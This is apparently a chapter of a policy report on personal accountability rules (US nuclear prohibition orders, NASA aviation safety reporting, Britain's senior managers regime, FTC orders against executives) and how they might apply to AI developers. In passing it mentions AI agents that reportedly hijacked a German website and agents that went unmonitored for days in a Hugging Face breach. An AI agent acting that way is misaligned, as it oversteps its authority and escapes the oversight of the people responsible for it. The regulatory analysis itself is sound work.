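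### The deliberate-misconduct rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants and other users of radioactive material. Until 1991 it could issue orders only to licence holders. If an engineer falsified records, the NRC could make the plant's owner remove the engineer from licensed work there, but it noted when proposing a new rule that such actions affected individuals only indirectly.

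The NRC's deliberate-misconduct rule now forbids employees and contractors from deliberately doing anything that causes a licence holder to break an NRC requirement, or would have if no one had caught it. It also forbids them from giving the NRC or their employer information that they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC. An AI evaluator who falsified a safety test would be doing something very similar.

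Carelessness doesn't violate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule against deliberate misconduct. However, the commission can penalize reactor operators, who hold personal licences, without proving that their misconduct was deliberate. In August 2024, for example, it cited three operators at one plant who had resumed their duties without finishing a required tour.

A prohibition order bans a person from all NRC-licensed work, whoever the employer is. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals*, a public list of sanctions, shows how much the orders vary.

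| Conduct | Restriction |
|---|---|
| A radiographer deliberately took a radiographic image of his own hand | One-year ban, and no supervising of radiography for three years |
| A company owner deliberately did radiography without the required NRC licence | Five-year ban |
| A doctor repeatedly broke rules on handling radioactive material | No serving as a radiation safety officer until he shows he has retrained, but he may still use the material |
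| A reactor operator hijacked a car at gunpoint and planned a robbery | Ban until he can show that the NRC can trust him |

After a fixed-term ban ends, the person often has to tell the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within 20 days of accepting their first job back in licensed work. The NRC can then watch them more closely without extending the ban.

Bans are rare. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 counts 73 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions, of which only one was a prohibition order, probably the three-year ban on a former radiography manager that the NRC (2024) announced that December. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 71. In 79% of those cases the NRC issued a notice without a fine. The NRC regards a high share of such notices as a good sign, because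 it means most companies find and correct their own violations.

The NRC can make a ban take effect before any hearing if the violation was wilful or public safety requires it. The person can ask a hearing officer to lift the ban in the meantime, and should normally get an answer within 15 days. To keep it in place, NRC staff need "adequate evidence", a lower standard than they must meet to win the full case. The commissioners accepted that someone might lose a job while waiting for a hearing, but decided that public safety mattered more.

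### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles in the lid and corroded the steel around them. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the high-pressure water inside.

The NRC had asked about these nozzles in 2001, after cracks appeared at other plants. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy, told it that inspections had found no visible sign of leakage, but the inspectors hadn't been able to see all of the nozzles. An NRC official later said the agency would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the leak, according to EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry*.

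The NRC banned four former employees for five years and a fifth for one year. One of the four, the engineer Andrew Siemaszko, appealed but then settled. He remained banned until April 2010 under the settlement, according to the NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case*. If he accepted a new job in licensed work, he would have to explain why the NRC should trust him to follow the rules.

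David Geisen, the manager of design engineering at Davis-Besse, fought his ban. An NRC enforcement panel had concluded that he knew by June 2001 that inspectors could not see every nozzle. In October he attended a meeting where colleagues were preparing slides that implied they could, and he did not correct them. The panel proposed a five-year ban partly because another employee at the plant had received the same ban for equally serious conduct.

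Geisen's lawyers told the NRC that the case should depend on what he knew, not on what he should have known. They also examined 47 other five-year bans from outside Davis-Besse and found direct evidence of intent in the summaries of 44. The case against Geisen relied more on inference from documents he had received and meetings he had attended.

Prosecutors meanwhile charged him with making false statements to the NRC. The judge told the jury that it could convict him if he knew the statements were false or if he had deliberately avoided finding out. The jury found him guilty but did not say which of the two it had found. An appeals court upheld the conviction.

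Geisen's conviction did not settle the ban case, although both concerned the same statements. The NRC's rule covered only actual knowledge, and the jury might have convicted him for deliberate ignorance. An NRC hearing board therefore had to decide for itself what Geisen had known, and in August 2009 it set the ban aside. The commissioners upheld the board's decision, according to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015).

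By the time he won, nearly three-quarters of the ban, which took effect in January 2006, had already passed. He had never asked for the quick ruling that might have lifted it early. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011), the board refused to make the government pay his legal fees.

The NRC later proposed extending its rule to deliberate ignorance, but dropped the idea in 2015 because it agreed with critics that the standard was too subjective to apply. Under the rule, managers therefore still have a reason not to ask about possible violations.

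### Proving what one person knew

Because knowledge is scattered in a large organisation, everyone who handled a false statement can plausibly say that they relied on someone else.

Repeated warnings make knowledge easier to prove. Suppose a safety officer reads only a third of the reports they receive. If one report mentioned a failed test, there is a 33% chance that the officer knew, too little to show that they more likely than not did. If three separate reports mentioned it, the chance rises to about 70%. (This assumes that whether the officer read one report says nothing about whether they read the others.)

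A regulator could also rely less on inference by changing what people sign. The officer could certify that they had read the original test results, and list any missing or incomplete tests, instead of certifying that the model is safe. If the statement were false, the regulator would have to prove only what the officer had read, which computer records might show.

### How pilots report mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

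The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Few people used it because the FAA could punish those who reported. NASA therefore took over as a neutral recipient in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has since received more than 2.3 million reports.

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, describes what happened on a form with a separate strip for their name and contact details. A NASA analyst may phone the pilot for more detail. NASA then returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing, keeps no copy of it, and removes identifying details from the report. The FAA cannot use the report to penalize anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

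Error reports can expose faults that punishing a pilot would not fix. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes two pilots near Las Vegas whom controllers had assigned an altitude of 3,500 feet. One of the pilots later learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure.

The FAA may still learn about a mistake from another source, such as radar. It can then investigate and record a violation, but under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if all of these conditions are met:

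- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the author's name. A pilot who deliberately broke a rule gets no waiver of the penalty, but NASA still keeps their report confidential if it doesn't involve a crime or accident.

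The waiver was originally broader, and one report protected everyone involved in an incident, whoever had filed it. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. Bond said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324, so the waiver had stopped roughly a quarter of the total. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

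Pilots' groups replied that the information was worth more than the lost cases. Congressman John Burton also found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA about a report within the 45-day limit. The two sides compromised by denying the waiver to people with earlier violations and protecting only the person who files, which gave every crew member a reason to send their own account.

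### Emergency revocation

When the FAA thinks a pilot is dangerous, it can revoke the pilot's certificate immediately, as it did in 2022 to a man who parachuted out of his plane and let it crash so that he could film it. Filing a safety report does not protect a pilot from revocation, because the waiver for those who file covers only fines and suspensions, and only for inadvertent violations.

The pilot has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to put the revocation on hold during an appeal. The NTSB must answer that request within five days and decide the appeal within 60. A pilot who loses can usually apply for a new certificate after a year, but has to qualify again from the beginning. Geisen waited more than three and a half years for a ruling on his ban. An AI regulator that suspended an engineer before a hearing should have to meet deadlines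 closer to those in aviation.

### Just culture and its critics

Many airlines and air traffic control organisations describe their approach as just culture, which means sorting conduct by fault before deciding whether to punish it. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2019) cites the psychologist James Reason's definition from a 1997 book. Reason wanted people to trust that they could report mistakes, but also to know which behaviour was unacceptable.

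One of Reason's tests is whether a colleague with similar training might have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, a replacement could make the same mistake. Employers usually support people who make honest errors, retrain those who have drifted into risky habits and punish those who are reckless or mean to cause harm.

Critics doubt that people can apply these categories fairly. *HindSight 18* (2013), a magazine issue from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, included an editorial titled "Just Culture in doubt". Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who contributed to the issue, has argued elsewhere that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it falls. A manager who knows that an accident followed a decision may call it reckless even if it looked normal at the time, and may prefer to blame an employee rather than admit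 that the schedule was impossible to meet.

Employers can also claim to have a safety culture without practising one. In 2007 a senior FAA official praised the safety culture of the agency's air traffic organisation, while a controllers' union representative described "a blame and punishment culture", according to Paylor (2007). Bond, by contrast, objected that protecting people from self-incrimination was different from excusing them from accountability.

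A court may also disagree with an employer about what deserves punishment. In 2011 a Swiss controller cleared two aircraft to take off on intersecting runways, and one of them had to stop. Nobody was hurt. The controller promptly reported the incident and faced no discipline, but prosecutors still brought a case in 2014, which ended without a conviction. According to Flying, pilots' and controllers' unions have since protested against convictions in other Swiss cases, accusing the country of using safety reports to start prosecutions.

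### What happens to the number of reports

Several countries have seen reporting change sharply after they punished or protected the people who file reports.

| Change | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|
| The FAA ended immunity for reporting near-collisions (1971) | Fell so far that the FAA abandoned the programme |
| NASA began receiving reports, with a waiver of penalties (1976) | Rose about tenfold |
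| Denmark had to disclose the contents of reports (1997) | Fell by half between 1996 and 1998 |
| Denmark made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive (2001) | Flight reports rose by more than 75% |
| A Dutch court convicted air traffic controllers (2002) | Controllers' reports fell by about half |
| American controllers gained a new protected programme (from 2008) | Rose from a previous peak of 1,689 a year to 8,474 in 2010 |

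The Dutch case shows that a prosecution can discourage reporting even when it ends without punishment. In 1998 an airliner at Amsterdam abandoned its take-off because a tug was pulling another aircraft across the runway. The court found three controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Moxon recorded a 50% fall in reports afterwards. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control organisation, also says reports "tumbled", though the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) mentions only two convictions.

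Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, links the fall in reporting in Denmark to a freedom of information law that forced the regulator to make the contents of reports public. The later rise is harder to interpret. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) shows that the country made it illegal not to report at the same time as it protected people who did, so either change could explain the rise.

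The American controllers' figures have a similar problem. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, writes that nearly all of the new reports came through secure websites, which probably made filing easier. Still, reporting moved in the expected direction in all six cases. This is fairly good evidence that fear of punishment or exposure keeps people from reporting, although none of the comparisons had a control group.

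It is much less clear how far the extra reports prevented accidents. After reports revealed that aircraft and vehicles were entering runways by mistake, Denmark campaigned against the problem, and such incidents in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to nine in 2006. But those figures come from reports, so some of the fall could reflect less reporting.

Counts can also mislead when they are incomplete. After the US government fired most of its air traffic controllers for striking in 1981, the FAA cited a fall in near-collision reports as a sign that flying was still safe, but it had left many reports out of its database. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, found that the FAA later raised its total for 1984 from 299 to 589.

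There is also little evidence about how the NRC's bans affect reporting. Measuring the effect would require comparing how often engineers at similar plants raised concerns before and after a ban. The Davis-Besse bans punished false statements rather than the corrosion, so they should have given honest engineers little reason to keep quiet. But an engineer who saw how long Geisen waited to clear his name might still have become more reluctant to put anything in writing.

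### What an AI incident report should protect

AI incident-reporting duties apply mainly to companies, which may not know about a mistake until an employee admits it. For example, an engineer who accidentally leaves a password where an AI agent could use it, and reports this promptly after realising, should not be fined, suspended or dismissed for the mistake. The regulator should not be able to use the report as evidence against the engineer or release the engineer's name.

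The body that receives such reports should have no power to punish the person who wrote them, just as NASA has none in aviation. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because only a few people may have had access to a particular AI model, whereas an altitude mistake could have happened on any of thousands of flights. The recipient might have to combine several incidents before publishing anything. Denmark also makes it an offence to breach the confidentiality of a report, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, and an AI law could do the same.

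A report should not protect someone who deliberately switched off a safeguard, falsified a test or stole a model. It also should not stop investigators from using logs and other independently obtained evidence, or prevent a company from temporarily moving a dangerous employee to other work. Nor should it protect anyone other than its author. Dutch prosecutors may use a report as evidence against other people. Under a similar rule, an engineer's report could help prove that an executive had ordered staff to skip a test, and the engineer would need protection from retaliation by that executive.

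Negligence is the difficult case. On the earlier assumptions, a five-year ban would cost a careless engineer about $4.3 million. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected cost of staying silent is about $430,000. Confessing would cost about $950,000 even if it reduced the ban to one year, so the engineer would be better off saying nothing. A small reduction in the ban for confessing would therefore achieve little when violations are hard to detect.

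Automatic records could change that calculation. In 1983 the NTSB used radar data to find cases where aircraft had come too close together but nobody had filed a report. If an AI company kept logs that staff could not alter, and these raised the chance of discovery to 50%, hiding the mistake would cost the engineer an expected $2.15 million, more than even a two-year ban at about $1.9 million.

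## Named responsibility for senior managers in British finance

In a large organisation, a dangerous decision can pass through so many committees that no one person seems to have made it. Britain's financial regulators deal with this by settling in advance which executive is responsible for each part of a business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, while the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. The two regulators' Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms.

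### How the regime works

A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role, such as chief executive or head of risk. The regulator considers whether the person is honest, competent and financially sound. The bank also submits a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person will be accountable for. It keeps a map of how its senior managers' responsibilities fit together, so that supervisors can spot gaps before anything goes wrong.

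Each senior manager must then take reasonable steps to make sure that their part of the business follows the rules. If it breaks them, the regulator can penalise the manager, but it has to prove that the manager did too little. (An early version of the law would have made managers prove that they had done enough, but Parliament dropped this in 2016.)

This standard is close to negligence. The American nuclear regulator lost its case against David Geisen because it couldn't prove what he knew about the inspections at Davis-Besse. A British financial regulator would have asked whether the inspections were his responsibility and whether he had done enough to check them. But the standard is less strict than the American doctrine under which a supermarket president was convicted over rats in a warehouse, because a manager who supervises well has a defence even if a subordinate breaks the rules.

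Firms themselves do most of the checking of staff below the senior managers. Each year they must assess every employee whose job could seriously harm the firm or its customers, and certify that the person is fit to do it. About 139,000 people hold such jobs, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026).

A firm that hires a senior manager or certified employee must also ask the person's previous employers for a regulatory reference. The reference covers at least the last six years and includes any disciplinary action for breaking the regulators' conduct rules. The FCA (2026) expects former employers to reply within four weeks on a standard form. If someone left before an internal investigation ended, the former employer should consider whether to mention the investigation, according to Linklaters' *UK streamlines senior manager accountability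 processes*. This is weaker than a duty to report every unfinished investigation, but it gives innocent people some protection.

The regulators can also issue a prohibition order, which bans a person from some or all regulated financial work. Its official purpose, like that of American industry bars, is to protect the public rather than to punish (LexisNexis, *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA prohibition of former Barclays CEO Staley*, 2025).

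### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its computer systems to a new platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, telephone and branch banking had serious failures. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, the disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress and a £48.65 million fine, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620.

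No single person had decided to start the move. TSB's board authorised a sub-committee to let a team of executives start it, and each department head signed a statement that their department was ready. But TSB's records listed Abarca as the owner of the risk that the move would disrupt services, and as the person responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, a sister company that was building the platform and would run it. The PRA could therefore concentrate on how he had supervised SABIS.

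SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers and considered four of them critical. On 5 April 2018 it sent Abarca a letter expressing confidence that the platform would be ready. At that point some tests were unfinished, and one critical supplier had not confirmed its readiness. Most of the suppliers' confirmations came with caveats, and the PRA regarded them as partly statements of good intention. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had questioned them.

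SABIS finished the remaining tests on 17 April, but Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. In a statement for the board dated the same day, he wrote that he was "satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon," referring to SABIS's assurance. The board's papers included a 972-page memo on the migration but not the SABIS letter.

TSB had moved a few services in advance, and they had repeatedly gone wrong, but Abarca did not ensure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS. The stakes were high because TSB could not realistically return to its old platform after the move. An AI company that publishes a model's weights is in the same position because it can't recall the copies.

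The PRA did not find Abarca dishonest or reckless. He had played a large part in postponing the move from November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he meant it to happen only when the bank was ready. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB, which may have made him too willing to trust it.

To set the fine, the PRA took 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then reduced that by 30% because he settled. He paid less than six weeks' income, five years after the failure, and the PRA did not ban him. Such a small, late fine is a weak financial deterrent, though the published findings may have cost him more in later earnings.

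Abarca's penalty was the first for breaking the conduct rules written specifically for senior managers, according to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*. But Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* points out that the PRA criticised his own assurance to the board, so the case did not settle when a manager is liable for misconduct by subordinates.

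### Jes Staley and the misleading letter

In 2019 Barclays sent the FCA a letter about the relationship between its chief executive, Jes Staley, and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley approved the letter, which denied that the two men were close and said their last contact was "well before" Staley joined the bank in 2015. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine him and ban him from senior roles, and he appealed.

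The Upper Tribunal upheld the ban in *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025). It found that Staley knew both statements were inaccurate and had been reckless in approving the letter, according to 4 Stone Buildings' *Staley v FCA* (2025). Outer Temple, another set of barristers' chambers, lists the three rules the FCA accused him of breaking, which required him to act with integrity, be open with regulators and disclose information a regulator would reasonably expect to receive.

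The last of these duties would be useful in AI. OpenAI officials reportedly kept quiet for weeks after learning that the company's agents had hijacked a German website. Under a similar rule, a senior manager who knew about the incident would have had a personal duty to make sure the regulator heard of it.

Staley's fine fell from £1.8 million to £1.1 million on appeal because Barclays had since withheld deferred shares he might have received, as Lewis Silkin's *Upper Tribunal upholds ban from financial services industry senior management* (2025) explains. The regulator based the fine on his income, so losing the shares reduced it. Lawmakers who wanted an AI executive to bear both the full fine and the loss of shares would need to base the fine on something else, such as the pay originally awarded.

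The FCA's ban on Jes Staley covers senior management and other influential roles at regulated financial firms, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA's prohibition against Jes Staley* (2025). It would not stop him from running an AI developer.

An earlier fine did not make Jes Staley careful with regulators. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined him about £642,000 over his response to an anonymous whistleblower's letter, as Global Relay recounts, and he kept his job. A year later he approved the letter about Epstein. Therese Chambers, the FCA's joint head of enforcement, said in the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* that he had taken "a calculated risk" that the regulator would believe him. If so, he judged the chance of discovery to be low, and a larger fine doesn't change that part of Becker's formula.

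### Few sanctions, and slow ones

The FCA has given figures on its investigations of senior managers in two replies to freedom of information requests, FOI8715 and FOI11771.

| | 2016 to 2021 | 2022 to late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations opened | 66 | 24 |
| Investigations closed | 21 | 31 |
| Ended in a fine or public censure | 2 | 2 |
| Ended in a ban | 1 | 0 |
| Ended in a written undertaking | 1 | 0 |
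| Ended without formal action | 17 | 28 |

About one in ten of these outcomes was a fine, censure or ban. The two replies count cases slightly differently, so the later column does not quite add up. The table also leaves out the PRA's case against Abarca and the tribunal's 2025 ruling on Staley.

The consultancy Bovill complained in 2021 that the regime "lacks bite", according to Financial Reporter's *FCA's SMCR investigations halve, despite extension to almost 50,000 firms*. The FCA has since opened more cases. Between November 2024 and July 2025 it began investigating seven senior managers, three of them chief executives, according to the law firm Ashurst.

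Cases still take a long time. The FCA's *Enforcement data* shows that 15 of the 36 enforcement operations of all kinds it closed in the year to March 2026 had lasted more than five years, though the FCA says it has brought ten recent operations to a public outcome within 16 months. Of the 36 closed operations, 56% led to enforcement action, up from 42% of those closed the year before.

The low number of sanctions doesn't show whether the regime works. Regulators can reject unsuitable candidates before they start, and the FCA counts those decisions separately from its enforcement figures. Managers may also supervise better because they know a failure would be traced to them. But the number would also be low if the regulator missed violations or dropped difficult cases.

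The FCA has also made little use of milder restrictions. It can attach conditions to a senior manager's approval without the person's agreement, which would be a form of supervised practice, but it did not change anyone's approval this way in either of the last two financial years.

### Cutting the regime back

In July 2025 the UK government proposed to loosen the regime, and the regulators aim to halve the burden on firms. The government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses to the plan. Most respondents wanted to remove the yearly certification requirement from statute, and several called the certificate a formality. A small minority thought certification made staff below the senior managers feel more accountable. These opinions are weak evidence about behaviour, because many came from firms that pay for certification, and no one compared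 conduct at firms with and without it.

The first changes came into force between April and September 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026). The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists them, including changes to criminal record checks and temporary cover for absent managers.

The regulators proposed much larger changes on 22 October 2026. The proposals would end formal certification, though firms would still have to check that staff were suitable. Firms could also fill some senior roles by notifying a regulator instead of waiting for approval. EconoTimes reports that the FCA expects this to save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what they spend on the regime, which implies they now spend about £430 million. The final rules are due in the first half of 2027, and the changes also depend on a bill in Parliament.

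The FCA accepts that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that some lawyers fear company-led appointments will let in "bad apples". The proposals would make the regulators more dependent on punishing managers after harm has occurred, which is the part of the regime with the most limited track record.

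An AI regulator should be cautious about copying this trade-off. A catastrophe could do far more damage than any later penalty could make up for, so checking people in advance would be worth more than in finance. It would also cost much less. Six senior roles at each of five frontier developers would mean only 30 approvals, and developers would not need to certify thousands of engineers every year.

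### Artificial intelligence in financial firms

British regulators asked firms whether to create a separate responsibility for AI, and the feedback was against it. Instead, the senior manager in charge of a business area is responsible for any AI used there (Noon, 2026, *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*). If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage, the head of retail lending has to take reasonable steps to oversee it.

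This is sensible for a bank, because the person who understands lending is better placed than a central AI officer to notice bad lending decisions. It also keeps other executives from treating AI as someone else's problem. The Abarca case suggests that a manager could not rely solely on an AI developer's assurance that its model was safe for its intended use, especially if the developer's own tests were incomplete.

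The same solution would not work at a frontier developer. AI is the whole business there, so making the person in charge of the business responsible for AI would leave the chief executive responsible for all of it. Responsibilities would have to be divided according to the stages at which safety can fail.

### Six responsibilities at a frontier developer

An AI law could require each large developer to assign the following responsibilities to named people.

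| Responsibility | Likely holder | An example of a reasonable step |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Head of evaluation | Read the original results and list every required test that is missing |
| Decisions to release a model | Chief executive | Record the safety team's advice and the reasons for any decision to overrule it |
| Security of model weights | Head of security | Hire outsiders to try to steal them |
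| Models in testing or internal use | Head of research | Make sure that someone is watching the agents and can stop them |
| Incident reports to the government | Chief lawyer | Compare reports with the company's own logs |
| Safety concerns raised by staff | A board member from outside the company | Follow up each concern and check for retaliation |

After the Hugging Face breach, a regulator with such a list would have known immediately whom to question. It could have asked the head of research what monitoring was in place and why it had missed the agents for days. The list would not have settled anyone's guilt, since the answers might have shown that the monitoring was reasonable.

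The British approach would also add something the FRONTIER Act lacks, a personal penalty for senior staff who neglect their responsibility for safety.

### Reasonable steps without settled standards

The PRA judged Abarca by asking whether his conduct fell within "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job. He had relied on a forecast as if it were a result, and had not asked for an update when the facts changed. The PRA could find fault with this without a perfect standard for bank software. A regulator could judge a manager at an AI company in the same way, even though AI companies don't yet agree on which tests show that a model is safe.

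A regulator could judge an AI executive in the same way. For example, a head of evaluation might tell the board that a model is ready, relying on a contractor's letter written before the biological-weapons tests were complete. The regulator could penalise this without deciding how dangerous the model was. It could also compare what the executive did with the company's safety framework, which the company wrote and presumably thought reasonable.

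Even under this approach, an executive could run every test in the framework and still miss a danger because the tests were badly designed. Two careful experts might also disagree about whether a surprising result justified a delay. The regulator should not penalise one of them merely because an accident later proved the other right. It could publish examples of good and bad conduct, as the PRA does, and update them as the science improves.

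Executives might also concentrate on producing evidence that they had been careful. TSB had more than 40 reports from consultants as well as its 972-page memo, but its board still did not get a clear account of the important weakness. A short list of unfinished tests would have been more useful than most of that paperwork. A regulator should therefore ask what a manager did about a warning and give little credit for the volume of documents.

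### Would companies appoint someone to take the blame?

A company might name a head of safety who had little power, then let that person take the punishment for the founders' decisions. The company could afford to compensate someone for that risk. On the earlier figures, a candidate who saw a 10% chance of a five-year ban would want roughly $430,000 in extra compensation, far less than a frontier developer could gain from an early release.

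British rules make this harder. The PRA treated Abarca as responsible because he was the most senior executive in charge of the bank's technology and had real influence, including a seat on the executive committee. Regulators can refuse to approve someone too junior for the job. Another senior management role covers people at a parent company who influence the firm from outside. That role would suit a founder who had given up a formal title but still decided when to release models.

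Before approving a head of evaluation, an AI regulator could also check whether that person has the power to delay a release, hire enough staff and speak to the board without the chief executive present. If not, the regulator should refuse the appointment or assign the responsibility to someone who does. The chief executive should always remain responsible for release decisions and should not be able to pass that responsibility to someone else by appointing a head of safety.

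Naming a person in advance can also strengthen their position. A head of evaluation who might lose their career over a false assurance has a good reason to refuse to sign one, and colleagues would find it harder to dismiss the refusal as excessive caution. But this works only if the company can't quickly replace that person with someone more obliging, so the regulator should have to approve the successor and should ask the person who left why they left.

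## Orders against technology executives in the United States and China

Unlike British banks, technology companies do not have to name responsible executives in advance, so a regulator usually has to decide whom to hold responsible after the harm has occurred. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has restricted a few technology executives after the fact, mostly through settlements. China has written bans on individuals into its data and cybersecurity laws.

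### The SpyFone ban

Scott Zuckerman ran Support King, a Puerto Rico company that sold phone-monitoring apps under the name SpyFone. Customers who installed an app on someone else's phone could secretly see that person's photos, text messages and location. One app could also take pictures and turn on the microphone. In August 2018, a hacker accessed data on about 2,200 people. Zuckerman told customers that the company was investigating with outside security experts and would work with the police, but the FTC alleged that he did neither.

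In September 2021 the FTC (2021) voted 5–0 to accept a settlement banning Zuckerman and his company from the surveillance business. He neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The final order, *In the Matter of Support King, LLC*, forbids him from "advertising, marketing, promoting, distributing, or offering for sale" monitoring products to consumers, or helping others to do so. A monitoring product is any software that "can track or monitor a user's activities on a Mobile Device".

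This ban covers a type of product, so Zuckerman can still run a software company that sells something else. The definition depends on what the software can do, so he could not avoid the ban by advertising the same app to worried parents. But it covers only phones and similar devices, and only sales to consumers, so selling monitoring software for office computers would probably be allowed. An AI regulator could likewise ban someone from releasing models with a particular dangerous capability, whatever the company said they were for, but it should not limit the ban to one kind of customer.

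The order calls the ban permanent but expires in December 2041. If the government sues over a violation before then, the order can run for 20 years from the date of the lawsuit.

Any other business that Zuckerman controls must also have a security programme if it collects personal information, even just an email address. If it collects the information online, an outside assessor must review the programme after six months and then every two years. The FTC approves the assessor, who may not rely solely on what managers claim. Zuckerman had to give the FTC a sworn list of all his businesses after a year, and he must report changes for ten years. The FTC can also demand documents, interview willing employees and send investigators posing as customers.

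### Why the FTC refused to lift the order

SpyFone closed, but Zuckerman started other businesses that collected personal information. In March 2023, FTC staff told him that he was violating the order. His first assessor had found several weaknesses in the security programme, despite accepting assurances without checking the evidence. Zuckerman improved the programme under FTC oversight, and by February 2024 a second assessor judged it adequate, though two areas still needed improvement.

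In June 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to cancel the order or exempt his new businesses. In *Petition to Reopen and Vacate or Modify FTC Consent Order*, Zuckerman (2025) described a restaurant in Puerto Rico and planned tourism ventures, and put the cost of compliance at more than $100,000 a year in legal fees, audits and lost working time. Over 20 years, discounted at 5% as in the earlier examples, that would come to about $1.2 million. He offered to keep the ban on selling monitoring software, so the supervision seems to have bothered him much more than the ban.

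The FTC refused to reopen the order against Zuckerman in December 2025. To reopen an order, a person must show that the law or the facts have changed significantly, or that the public interest requires it. A change that was foreseeable at the time of the settlement doesn't count. The commissioners reasoned that SpyFone's closure was an intended result of the ban. They also said the petition contradicted itself, because Zuckerman had sworn that his businesses had no connection to data collection but complained of costs that would be minimal for a business that collected no data.

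The FTC said he had also failed to comply in three of the previous four years. The failures it described concerned data security, and the commissioners did not address whether he had obeyed the ban on monitoring products.

About 21 of the 27 public comments opposed Zuckerman's request. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, and five other organisations argued that relaxing the order would embolden other companies that sell tools for stalking. They also warned that the FTC might find it harder to respond if he reoffended with no order in force. The first argument is plausible, but the groups had no evidence that the ban had made any other seller quit. The second is stronger, because the order already gives the FTC a way to inspect his businesses.

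Some lawyers think these orders last too long. Kelley Drye's *John Villafranco and Andrea deLorimier Propose Reforms to FTC Consent Order Durations* argues that violations generally happen in the first few years. Zuckerman's early failures fit that pattern, although the FTC said in 2025 that some compliance problems remained. The social media company X has asked the FTC to end its 2022 privacy order. Terrell (2026), in *John Villafranco Quoted on FTC Consent Orders*, cites a report that this could lead to changes in the usual 20-year term. An AI regulator could set a long term but give the person a reason to comply from the start by letting them apply for an early end after several clean assessments.

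### The order that follows Drizly's chief executive

Drizly was an alcohol delivery service that Uber bought in 2021. In 2020, a hacker took data on about 2.5 million Drizly customers by using a password that one of the company's executives had reused elsewhere. The FTC alleged that Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had known about security weaknesses since 2018. Rellas had hired other senior executives, but none to run data security.

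The FTC's *In the Matter of Drizly, LLC*, a settlement that became final in January 2023, lets Rellas take any job. But if he takes a leading role at another company with enough customer data, he has 180 days to "ensure that the business has established and implemented" a security programme. The company must assess its risks and run a simulated attack every year, and look for weaknesses in its systems every four months.

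| | Zuckerman | Rellas |
|---|---|---|
| Banned work | Selling phone-monitoring software to consumers | None |
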